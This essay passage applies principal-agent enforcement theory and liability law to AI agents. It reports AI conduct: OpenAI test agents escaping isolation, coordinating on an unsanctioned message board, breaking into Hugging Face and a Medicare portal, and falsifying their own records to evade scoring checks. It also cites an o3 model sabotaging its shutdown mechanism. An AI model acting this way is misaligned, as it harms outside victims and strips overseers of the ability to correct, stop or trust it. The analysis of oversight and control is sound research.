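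Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest a system with several ranks of enforcers, in which each rank punishes the one below and the public withdraws its cooperation only if the top rank fails. This is easier to believe than a whole society ceasing to cooperate because one policeman let a thief go. They argue that the same threat can stop enforcers from robbing people, provided that robbery is as visible as failing to punish. A policeman who secretly takes money to let a thief go is safer from punishment, much like an informer who settles with the offender before anyone else knows of the breach. Dixit (2009) similarly regards private institutions as an essential guard against government misbehaviour.

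A principal can rely on the public to discipline his enforcers only if the public shares his aims. The producers in this model want the enforcer to punish offenders, but juries in ports where people hated the embargo wanted offenders to go unpunished.

### When courts and neighbours strengthen each other

Jackson and Xing (2019), in *The Complementarity between Community and Government in Enforcing Norms and Contracts*, conclude instead that community punishment makes official punishment more effective. In their model, people need others to do tasks for them, such as looking after children or repairing a house, and they exchange some tasks with neighbours and others with strangers on a market. Neighbours shun anyone who fails to return a favour, and the state fines people it catches cheating on the market. If the neighbours hear about the fine, they shun the cheat as well.

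In Jackson and Xing's example, a task costs 1 if you do it yourself, 0.8 if a neighbour does it and 0.4 if a stranger on the market does it. People are patient enough that losing 1 a year for ever weighs as much as losing 20 today. If neighbours did all your tasks, being shunned would cost you 0.2 × 20 = 4. Doing a neighbour's task costs you 0.8, so fear of being shunned makes you do it only if neighbours handle at least a fifth of your tasks.

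On the market, a person who cheats saves 0.4 and pays a fine of 0.5 if the state catches him. If all tasks are on the market, the state has to catch 80% of cheats to deter them. If neighbours handle a fifth of the tasks, they shun a cheat when they hear of his fine, which happens half the time, and he loses another 0.8. This raises his average loss when caught from 0.5 to 0.9, so the state needs to catch only 44% of cheats.

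The best split of tasks between the market and neighbours depends on the cost of catching cheats. Let c be the cost per person of catching every cheat, with lower rates of detection costing proportionally less. If c is below 0.225, it is best to do everything on the market, where tasks are cheapest. Between 0.225 and 0.405, neighbours should handle exactly a fifth of the tasks, since a smaller share would not keep them honest with each other. Above 0.405, their share rises gradually, reaching three-eighths when c is about 0.78. Beyond that, catching cheats costs so much that people should exchange everything with their neighbours.

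Corruption breaks the connection between state fines and shunning by neighbours. If the state often fines innocent people, neighbours learn less from a fine and eventually stop shunning people who are fined. The state in the example then has to catch 80% of cheats again. People who expect to lose their neighbours' trust whatever they do also have less reason to protect it. Jackson and Xing cite an estimate that nearly 60% of African American men who had not finished high school had spent time in prison by age 35.

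Jackson and Xing's result differs from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's because the two models make different assumptions. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, producers contribute to something everyone shares before they know whom they will meet, so they cannot punish an offender without also hurting the enforcer. Jackson and Xing assume that neighbours do favours for one person at a time and can therefore refuse them to a cheat alone. The state in their model catches cheats at a given cost, and they do not ask what makes its officials do the work, so shunning a cheat cannot weaken an official's reason to catch the next one.

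The source of the enforcer's reward may be the more important difference, because Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that an effective enforcer works best without the group's help even when the group can exclude an offender without punishing anyone else. Jackson and Xing's model is the better guide if officials live on a salary from a distant capital. The conflict Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe is more likely if officials depend on the goodwill and prosperity of the people they police.

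The evidence for either model is thin. Jackson and Xing report that the rule of law is more strongly correlated with higher national income in countries where people say they can count on their community, but they warn that this does not establish a cause. The published version, *The Incentive Complementarity Between Formal and Informal Enforcement* (Jackson and Xing, 2024), keeps the main result that shunning people caught cheating on the market makes them more honest both in the market and among their neighbours.

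### Testing the monitor

When officers reliably do their work, an inspector has a reason to stop checking it. Suppose the officers maintain roads, and visiting a road takes the inspector some effort. If every officer does his work, the inspector can stay at home, report that all the roads are in good repair, and always be right. Once the officers realise this, they stop working. Sending a second inspector to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second has the same reason to stay at home.

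David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes that the principal secretly tell a few agents to misbehave, so that he knows what an honest monitor should find. In the road example, the principal might tell one officer in ten to leave his roads unrepaired, and penalise the inspector whenever his report does not match the secret instruction. An inspector who stays at home and reports that everything is fine will be wrong one time in ten. If the penalty for a wrong report is more than 20, he does better to pay the 2 it costs to inspect.

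An officer whom the inspector reports as idle receives the usual penalty unless the officer was told to be idle. Officers therefore follow their instructions, and the inspector's reports are accurate.

The principal would like to order as little neglect as possible. If he secretly tells only one officer in a hundred to neglect his duty, the inspector's penalty for a wrong report has to be 200. An inspector with savings of 250 could pay the penalty needed for tests as rare as one in 125, but no rarer. If there were no limit on what the inspector could pay, the principal could bring deliberate neglect as close to zero as he liked. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement.

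Undercover officials who carry fake weapons through airport security use a similar idea, but their secret is easier to keep because they work for the principal and are not among the people the screeners normally check. A road officer, by contrast, might tell the inspector what his instruction was. The inspector could then write the expected report without leaving home, and the officer could neglect his roads whatever the instruction said. Together they would save 32, so the scheme fails if they trust each other enough to make the deal.

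The deliberate breach also has to look like a real one. If the principal only tells officers to take down signposts, the inspector will check the signposts and ignore the bridges. But if the principal tells an officer to let a bridge decay, someone could be killed.

The inspector, in turn, has to trust the principal. Only the principal and the officer know the instruction, so a dishonest principal could falsely claim that he had told an idle officer to work, or a working officer to stay idle, and collect the penalty from an inspector who had reported correctly. The principal could reassure the inspector by leaving a sealed copy of each instruction with someone else before the inspection, as long as that person does not sell it to the inspector.

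## AI agents: who can observe and correct them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on outside systems with little supervision. Suppose a company gives one a budget to order supplies, and it buys from a forbidden supplier because the price is lower. Discretionary control requires someone who can discover this, give the agent new orders, and remove or change it if it disobeys. With AI agents, different parties often hold these powers.

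### Developer, deployer and user

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. A language model plans. The harness, a program around the model, turns its output into actions and can make the agent wait for approval before it acts. The scaffold is other software that connects the model to tools such as a memory or a spreadsheet.

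The developer trains the model and holds its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Only the developer can retrain the model, unless it publishes the weights. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, usually chooses the agent's tools, accounts and budget. It can withdraw any of these, stop a run, and log every action the tools carry out. The user sets the task and may see only the result.

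If the ordering agent uses a forbidden supplier, an employee can tell it not to do that again, and the company can cancel the agent's payment card. Only the developer can make the model less likely to ignore such rules in general, but the developer may never hear about the purchase. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see what passes through the model, but doesn't know which suppliers the company has forbidden.

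A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of this control, because anyone, including an attacker, can then run the model on their own machines, where no provider can refuse their requests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used such a model when it investigated an attack on its own systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because these contained the attacker's commands. They then switched to a model with published weights, which they ran on their own machines.

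One organisation can also hold all three roles, as OpenAI did in the two incidents described below. It could instruct its agents, cut off their access, stop them and retrain them without asking anyone.

### Information, authority, loyalty and delegation

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies principal-agent economics and the common law of agency to AI. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

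The user can see the money come in but not how the agent earned it, which is again the problem of hidden action. The order also leaves the agent a lot of authority. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform it likes, and how often it should report back or ask for consent. An experienced employee would guess much of this from knowing his employer, but the user can't be sure an AI agent will do the same.

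Kolt also discusses loyalty. An agent might, for instance, favour a platform its developer owns over one where the user would earn more. Delegation is a further problem. The agent may pass some of the work to other agents, human or artificial, so that the user depends on agents he did not choose and has never heard of. Whoever supervises the first agent may not see what the others do.

The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that they might fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions and work at great speed and scale. A week's delay in dismissing an idle road officer does little harm, but an AI agent can take thousands of actions over a weekend.

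### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the tests. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into part of Hugging Face's systems without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack.

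OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to one of the tests. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders in charge did not realise how much the agents were communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July.

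Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, with the help of AI that sorted its security alerts. It shut the agents out, replaced the stolen credentials, reported the attack to law enforcement, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. But it did not know whose model was behind the attack, so it could not ask anyone to stop the agents. OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know they were its own. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

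Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests and announced its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible and locked away the models' weights.

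In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw some of what the agents were doing but did not judge it serious enough to stop the tests. When a developer stops a test, it loses time and results, but if the test continues, much of the harm may fall on outsiders. We don't know whether this influenced the staff on call. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of who knew what comes from OpenAI.

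OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had software monitoring the written reasoning of many of its agents, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI worked it out afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on the alert of 27 June.

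OpenAI has since changed how staff must respond to alerts. In the most serious cases, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the rule in court, where the accused must go free if the evidence is doubtful. Pausing when in doubt makes sense when a pause does much less harm than a breach and staff can restart an agent that did nothing wrong.

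### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI told the government that its review had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

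Nobody noticed the breach until August, when OpenAI found it while going through old records after the attack on Hugging Face. By then the run was long over, so OpenAI could not stop it. OpenAI could still have warned the Australian government immediately, but it waited until 10 September. It then emailed a public address for security tips, where staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the message the next day. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

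For about four weeks, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government website that the government did not know about and could not fix. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. But warning a victim requires much less evidence than punishing someone.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Victims can act as accusers only if they know that something has happened to them. Hugging Face knew because it had good detection and the agents did a great deal in its systems. The government had less to detect, because the Medicare agent read some files and left.

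OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things that nobody intended. Its review of past tests goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI also says it now monitors models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

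### Dismissal without a job premium

Dismissing a road officer ends his control of the roads and deters other officers from breaking the rules. The threat of dismissal deters them only if their job carries a premium over the work they could get elsewhere. An AI agent earns no salary and has no worse job to fall back on, so it has no premium to lose and the threat doesn't deter it, however closely it is monitored. A developer could try to train a model to value staying in service, but this would give it a reason to hide its breaches and resist being stopped.

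Watching a sample of agents achieves much less without the threat of dismissal. A superior who visited one road officer in four could keep all 200 at work if the pay premium was large enough. But a company that can only stop AI agents has to catch each breach as it happens, so watching one run in four prevents at most about a quarter of the breaches.

Removing an AI agent also accomplishes less than removing a road officer. The officer's replacement is a different person who may be more diligent, while a new agent that runs on the same model has the same weights and therefore largely the same tendencies. Copies do not all act alike, however. OpenAI found that some agents saw what the others were doing on the message board and declined to take part. To dismiss a model, someone has to stop every copy and every modified version. OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family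 on 29 July, six days after it reported the shutdown.

Delegation makes removing an agent even harder. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that one agent gave out roughly 10% of all the assignments on the message board during its active periods. Stopping this agent would not have cancelled the assignments it had already given out, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this one agent.

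The organiser had taken over from the agent that started the board. OpenAI also reports that on 19 July agents running on a different model used material that the earlier agents had left in storage. An investigator therefore has to find the agent, its helpers, its successors and anything it left behind.

The agents did respond to a different threat, though not by behaving better. From a paper about the test, they had concluded that the scoring software would disqualify any agent that got its answer by cheating. Many of them therefore worked on ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. (OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have handed in the answers they already had.)

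These agents had little to lose by cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An agent with an impossible task scores nothing if it works honestly, so disqualification takes nothing away from it, just as a fine takes nothing from an officer who owns nothing. An agent would have something to lose if it could score well by admitting that a task was impossible.

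Words like "concluded" describe what the agents wrote and did. Reid and colleagues use similar language, but warn that it does not imply human-like understanding or intent.

Dismissal can still be a threat to the developer, which, unlike the agent, cares about losing revenue when a company stops using its model. For the threat to work, the company must know about the breach and have another supplier it can switch to. The threat also does not help victims such as Hugging Face, which was not using the agents that attacked it.

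### Correction by retraining

To retrain a model, the developer gives it many tasks, scores what it does, and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. A threat gives the officer a stronger reason not to neglect his roads, but he wants to neglect them as much as before. Retraining can remove the tendency to break a rule, which amounts to reducing the gain from a breach until no threat is needed.

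The closest human counterpart to retraining a model is the professional training that Arrow thought helped keep doctors and others responsible. But a school has to teach each person separately and cannot be sure what they will do after they leave, while a developer can retrain a model once and then replace every copy it controls.

This restores some of the value of watching a sample. Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a model, and each has a 1% chance per day of a certain kind of breach. Staff read one run in four. The copies commit an average of 14 breaches a week, and the staff have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. If they recognise it and the developer can train the tendency away, all 200 copies improve. By contrast, a superior who catches one idle road officer learns little about the other 199.

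OpenAI plans to correct its models in this way. It is adding training tasks that reward a model for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other tasks are meant to teach models to distrust instructions from anyone without authority, because in July some agents obeyed other agents that had no authority.

Training may also have helped cause the problem. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and probed its surroundings for ways to cheat. The training then reinforced this behaviour, much as Sears's pay scheme had reinforced unnecessary repairs.

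A developer can correct only what its scoring detects. If an agent cheats and the scoring misses it, the agent gets a high score and training makes the cheating more likely. If the scoring catches only clumsy cheating, training may favour cheating that is better hidden. Falsified records are therefore more damaging with AI agents than with officers, because the developer may train on them.

### Agents in other organisations' systems

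So far one company has had power over all the agents. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, and describe two other arrangements in which a deployer has less power. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. In an open environment, agents use public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

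If a company's ordering agent works only on the company's own systems, the company can stop it, check its records and change its permissions. On a marketplace, the agent also deals with suppliers' agents, which the company has no right to inspect or stop. The marketplace operator can exclude an agent that cheats, somewhat like the private judge at a medieval fair, if the rules allow it and other members report what happened. But the operator may not want to exclude an agent that belongs to a large customer, for fear of losing that customer.

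On the open internet, even exclusion is difficult. Controls depend on standards for agents' identities, which Reid and colleagues list as a gap. Without a register that everyone recognises, nobody can exclude an agent everywhere, and an agent that one website blocks can appear elsewhere under another name. Failures can also spread between agents. If agents from fifty companies copy a false price from each other, each company can stop only its own. Reid and colleagues try to identify who could act on each risk, and find that some risks fall to no existing actor.

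An agent can also move from one arrangement to another. OpenAI designed its tests as a closed system under its sole control, but the agents got out onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could stop them throughout. However, it could no longer see everything they did, and some of the evidence was now in Hugging Face's records.

### Whether AI agents are easier to control than officers

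There is a good case that a principal can control AI agents better than it can control any human officer. No road officer has ever left a complete record of his working day or of his reasons. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. Hugging Face used AI to review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would normally have taken days.

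A developer can also repeat a situation with one thing changed, whereas nobody can rerun last winter to see whether a road officer would have mended the bridge under different orders. After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on these tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and harness. Secret tests of the kind Rahman proposed are also safer with AI agents, because they can use a simulated bridge.

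These advantages are greatest when one organisation runs the agents, records what they do, reads the records in time, and can retrain the model. OpenAI met most of these conditions in June and July, but the evidence of the Medicare breach remained unread in its files for almost two months. OpenAI now spends more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of such data. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia.

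No one can read that much without help from AI, and METR, which used AI agents for much of its own analysis, described them as often unreliable. Monitoring by AI therefore brings back the problem of who checks the monitor. It also depends on agents continuing to write their reasoning in a form people can follow. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last.

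Outsiders see only what the developer shows them. OpenAI gave METR's team unusually wide access over six working days, but kept the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report discloses any removals that were important to its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Without these measures, users and deployers would have little evidence for checking a developer's account of its own agents.

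## AI agents: whom a legal penalty can reach

If an AI agent that orders goods for a company cheats a supplier, a court cannot fine the agent, because it owns nothing and the law does not recognise it as a person. Its payment card, budget and access to suppliers' websites all belong to the company that deployed it. The court can fine that company or the developer. Some scholars would also let agents own property that a court could take, and others would let a register or a marketplace block a misbehaving agent from doing business.

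### Making people pay for what the software did

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another person will act for him and under his control. Software does not fit this definition, which affects who is liable when it does damage. An employer normally has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of his work, even if the employer chose and supervised him carefully. But that rule requires a wrong by the employee, and when a careful company's AI agent does damage, arguably nobody has committed one. The victim may then have to show that the company or the developer was careless, unless the law makes them pay even when they are not at fault.

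Companies have had little success blaming the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about C$800. In the same year a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue his claim that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide the claim itself.

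California has since adopted the Canadian tribunal's answer by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute creates no new liability, so the victim still has to prove the rest of his case. The defendant can still argue that he could not have foreseen the harm.

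Blycha and colleagues think this last argument should usually fail. Courts ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. AI agents have exceeded their instructions in enough public cases that a company ought to know its own agent might, so on this view the agent's unpredictability is a reason for the company to take more care.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive requires a victim to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof too difficult, the court may presume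 the defect or the causal link, which helps when a victim can observe conduct but not prove it.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury or for damage to private property and data. A company in Hugging Face's position could not use it, and neither could a supplier that lost money to a dishonest ordering agent. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made claims based on fault easier.

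Making the deployer pay works well when he can also fix the problem. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose AI tools handled his sales and sometimes quoted the wrong price. He honoured the prices customers had seen and kept testing the software to prevent more mistakes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest legal test so far began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents into other people's systems. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, an old category of legal wrong whose classic example is blocking a public road. No court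 has ruled on either claim.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is less than OpenAI spends in a day searching its old records for such incidents. The total could be much larger if the court counted differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a separate violation.

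The other remedies would probably matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is suing over, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also wants an order requiring the company to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge who issued such an order could punish OpenAI for disobeying it without waiting for another victim. The judge would then have some of a superior's power to direct the company, but would still depend on others to report whether it was obeying.

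OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That does not answer the allegations, but the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. If a developer that searches its records and reports what it finds ends up in court, other developers may search less thoroughly. Suppose an unreported incident has a one-in-four chance of coming to light and then costs the developer 100. Reporting it is cheaper only if the penalty for a reported incident is below 25. A lawmaker who wants reports therefore has to punish concealment much more heavily than a reported incident.

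### Deployers who cannot pay and harms with many causes

Many deployers are far poorer than OpenAI. Suppose a small company has assets of $100,000, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $2 million of damage. Monitoring that would prevent the damage costs $8,000 a year. The expected damage is $20,000 a year, so the monitoring is worth having. But the company can lose no more than $100,000, or $1,000 a year on average, so it doesn't buy the monitoring. A stricter liability rule would not change its decision, because the company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay for the damage.

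A lawmaker could require such companies to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay $2 million would charge an unmonitored company at least $20,000 a year, so the company would rather pay for monitoring. The insurer then has to check that the monitoring takes place, so it becomes another enforcer with its own money at stake. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

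The victim could also sue the developer, which usually has more money. This is fair if the model was defective, but less fair if the deployer gave a sound model reckless instructions. A developer that has published the model's weights may have no way of knowing who runs it or for what purpose.

Sometimes no single contributor is necessary for a harm to occur. Suppose ten companies' agents copy a false price from one another and do $1 million of damage to a market. All ten companies were careless, but carelessness by any eight would have been enough to cause the damage. Each company can therefore truthfully say that the damage would have happened even if it had been careful. If only eight had been careless, none of those eight could say so. If that were a defense, a ninth company's carelessness would excuse the other eight.

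Courts can avoid this absurd result by asking whether each defendant was a substantial factor in the harm, or by dividing the loss among everyone who contributed. If the ten companies split the damage equally, each pays $100,000, so a company that can prevent its agent's part in the harm for $50,000 has a reason to do so. Once three companies take the precaution, the seven careless ones are too few to cause the damage. None of the three would then drop the precaution, because the damage would occur and the eight careless companies would pay $125,000 each. But a court can divide the loss only if it knows which agents took part and who sent them.

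### Telling one agent from another

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and calls on models from other companies. Three months later, federal agents tell the user that his network has been using a defence contractor's wireless access point without permission. Nobody will claim the agent named in the logs, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

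Arbel and colleagues call the task of tying each action to a responsible human "thin" identity. Users and developers have a reason to make this harder, since a clear record exposes them to liability. But Arbel and colleagues argue that even a perfect record would not be enough. A shop cannot prevent every crime its employees might commit, so the law also punishes the employees, who know their own plans and can easily refrain. AI agents make many decisions that no human reviews, because reviewing them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The law should therefore be able to impose a loss that hinders the agent's goals.

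This requires "thick" identity, which means separating agents into units that each pursue stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues explain why using identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's offences, leaving Betty free to carry on. The law would have to punish the twins separately in the first case and together in the second.

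Seventeen copies of a model can be one agent or seventeen, depending on what each copy pursues. Copies with identical weights can have different instructions and memories. Some may work for the group's success, and others only for their own task. Nobody can yet reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and two copies may behave alike for different reasons. An agent's weights, instructions and memories can also change gradually until none of the original agent remains to be punished.

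### Giving agents property to lose

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid these questions with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans own it and must disclose their ownership, but AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's digital certificate. The AI system in charge can issue limited passes to others, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. The A-corp is liable for everything done under a valid pass, so a victim does not need to know which copy acted.

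A-corps are supposed to develop coherent goals on their own. Whatever an AI system pursues, it needs resources, above all computing power. If a manager gives wide powers to a system with different goals, the A-corp's money will go to those goals or to paying for that system's offences. Managers therefore have reason to share power cautiously, and A-corps whose managers share it too freely should run out of money and disappear. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent, and fines would deter it by leaving less money for its goals.

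Software companies routinely use digital keys and limited passes, but the A-corp is only a proposal. It would deter only agents that plan well ahead. An agent whose task ends this week has no use for money afterwards, much like the road officer in his last year, so a fine that a court imposes two years later would not affect its plans.

Owners could also give an A-corp very little money and let it take large risks. Arbel and colleagues favour limiting owners' liability to what they have invested, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They reply that courts can already pursue owners personally when a company has too little capital, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

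A harder problem is that Anna and Betty could each run an A-corp. Suppose copies of one model, all pursuing the same goal, run two A-corps. One has assets of 10 and does the risky work, while the other has 1,000 and commits no offences. An offence that gains 30 for the shared goal then puts only 10 at risk. Courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to escape a debt, but the two companies could share the gains through ordinary trade. The certificate identifies who owns the property but doesn't show that the companies share a goal.

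A threatened loss may also lead an agent to resist the punishment. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. An agent that acts to preserve its resources could obey the law, or it could try to avoid the penalty by moving the money and altering the records.

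Desai and Riedl reject the idea of steering AI agents with incentives and penalties, because agents are software and engineers can limit what they can do. They rely partly on application programming interfaces, the fixed channels through which one program makes requests of another. For example, if a pizzeria's interface accepts at most twenty pizzas per order, no agent can use it to order a thousand. Companies already set such limits, which make much enforcement unnecessary. But the limits constrain only agents that use the channel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw to get around barriers.

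### Registers, collateral and refusal to deal

Some agents might have no owner to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship. If a ship does damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victim. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

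Courts have long arrested ships, but extending the practice to AI agents is still only a proposal. A court could seize an agent's funds if they were in a bank that obeyed it. Arresting the software is less promising because, unlike a ship, an agent can be in several places at once, and a copy may be running in another country.

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which includes a public register tying every agent to at least one legal person. Current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under AULA, software would check an agent's authority each time it acted, and revoking that authority would stop its dealings. Organisations would admit only registered agents. This would make it possible to cut off an agent without first winning a lawsuit, but someone would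 still have to decide when revocation was justified. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs testing in practice and is limited by agents that stay outside the register.

Ruan (2026) adds collateral in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposing that an agent's backers deposit tokens on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. If the agent broke the rules, the system would confiscate part of its deposit and suspend its payments. Separate bodies would set the task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan illustrates the scheme with a design for settling cross-border payments, not with results from agents that had deposits at stake. His working paper has not been peer reviewed, and he is affiliated with the foundation whose token the scheme would use. Like other bonds, the deposit also penalizes the person who put up the money more directly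 than the agent.

Exclusion is a weak penalty if an offender can return as a new copy. Suppose a seller's agent can gain 300 by cheating, with a one-in-four chance of being caught. The threat of losing its registration deters the seller only if the loss would cost him at least 1,200. If he can register a fresh copy for 50, and buyers' distrust of newcomers costs him another 250 in lost sales, he loses just 300. Making newcomers wait longer or deposit more would deter cheating more strongly, but it would also burden honest newcomers. Excluding the owner along with the agent would be better, provided that the register can detect when he returns behind another company.

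Counterparties also have to recognise an agent before they can refuse it. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity for sending agents disguised as human customers into Amazon's online shop, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). The lawsuit suggests that counterparties may still need a court to enforce a refusal.

### Whether penalties change what language models do

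These proposals all assume that an agent will behave differently if it or its deployer stands to lose something. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve language models, each acting as a purchasing assistant that had to choose a printer toner supplier for a simulated company. A state environmental rule required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

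When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time and the other two complied 96% and 83% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Under the condition p × F ≥ g, a fine of that size deters only if detection is certain, so an assistant that cared only about money should break the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in its Gemma 4. Five models still complied every time, so the figures for this comparison contradict the paper's statement that penalty information reduced compliance in every model.

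A weak fine thus did worse than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this result with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children later after the centres began fining lateness, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A simpler explanation is that a model told only that the law requires something may act as though breaking it would have serious consequences, and telling it that the fine is small and an audit unlikely lowers the expected penalty. Comparing a weak fine with no fine cannot separate the two explanations.

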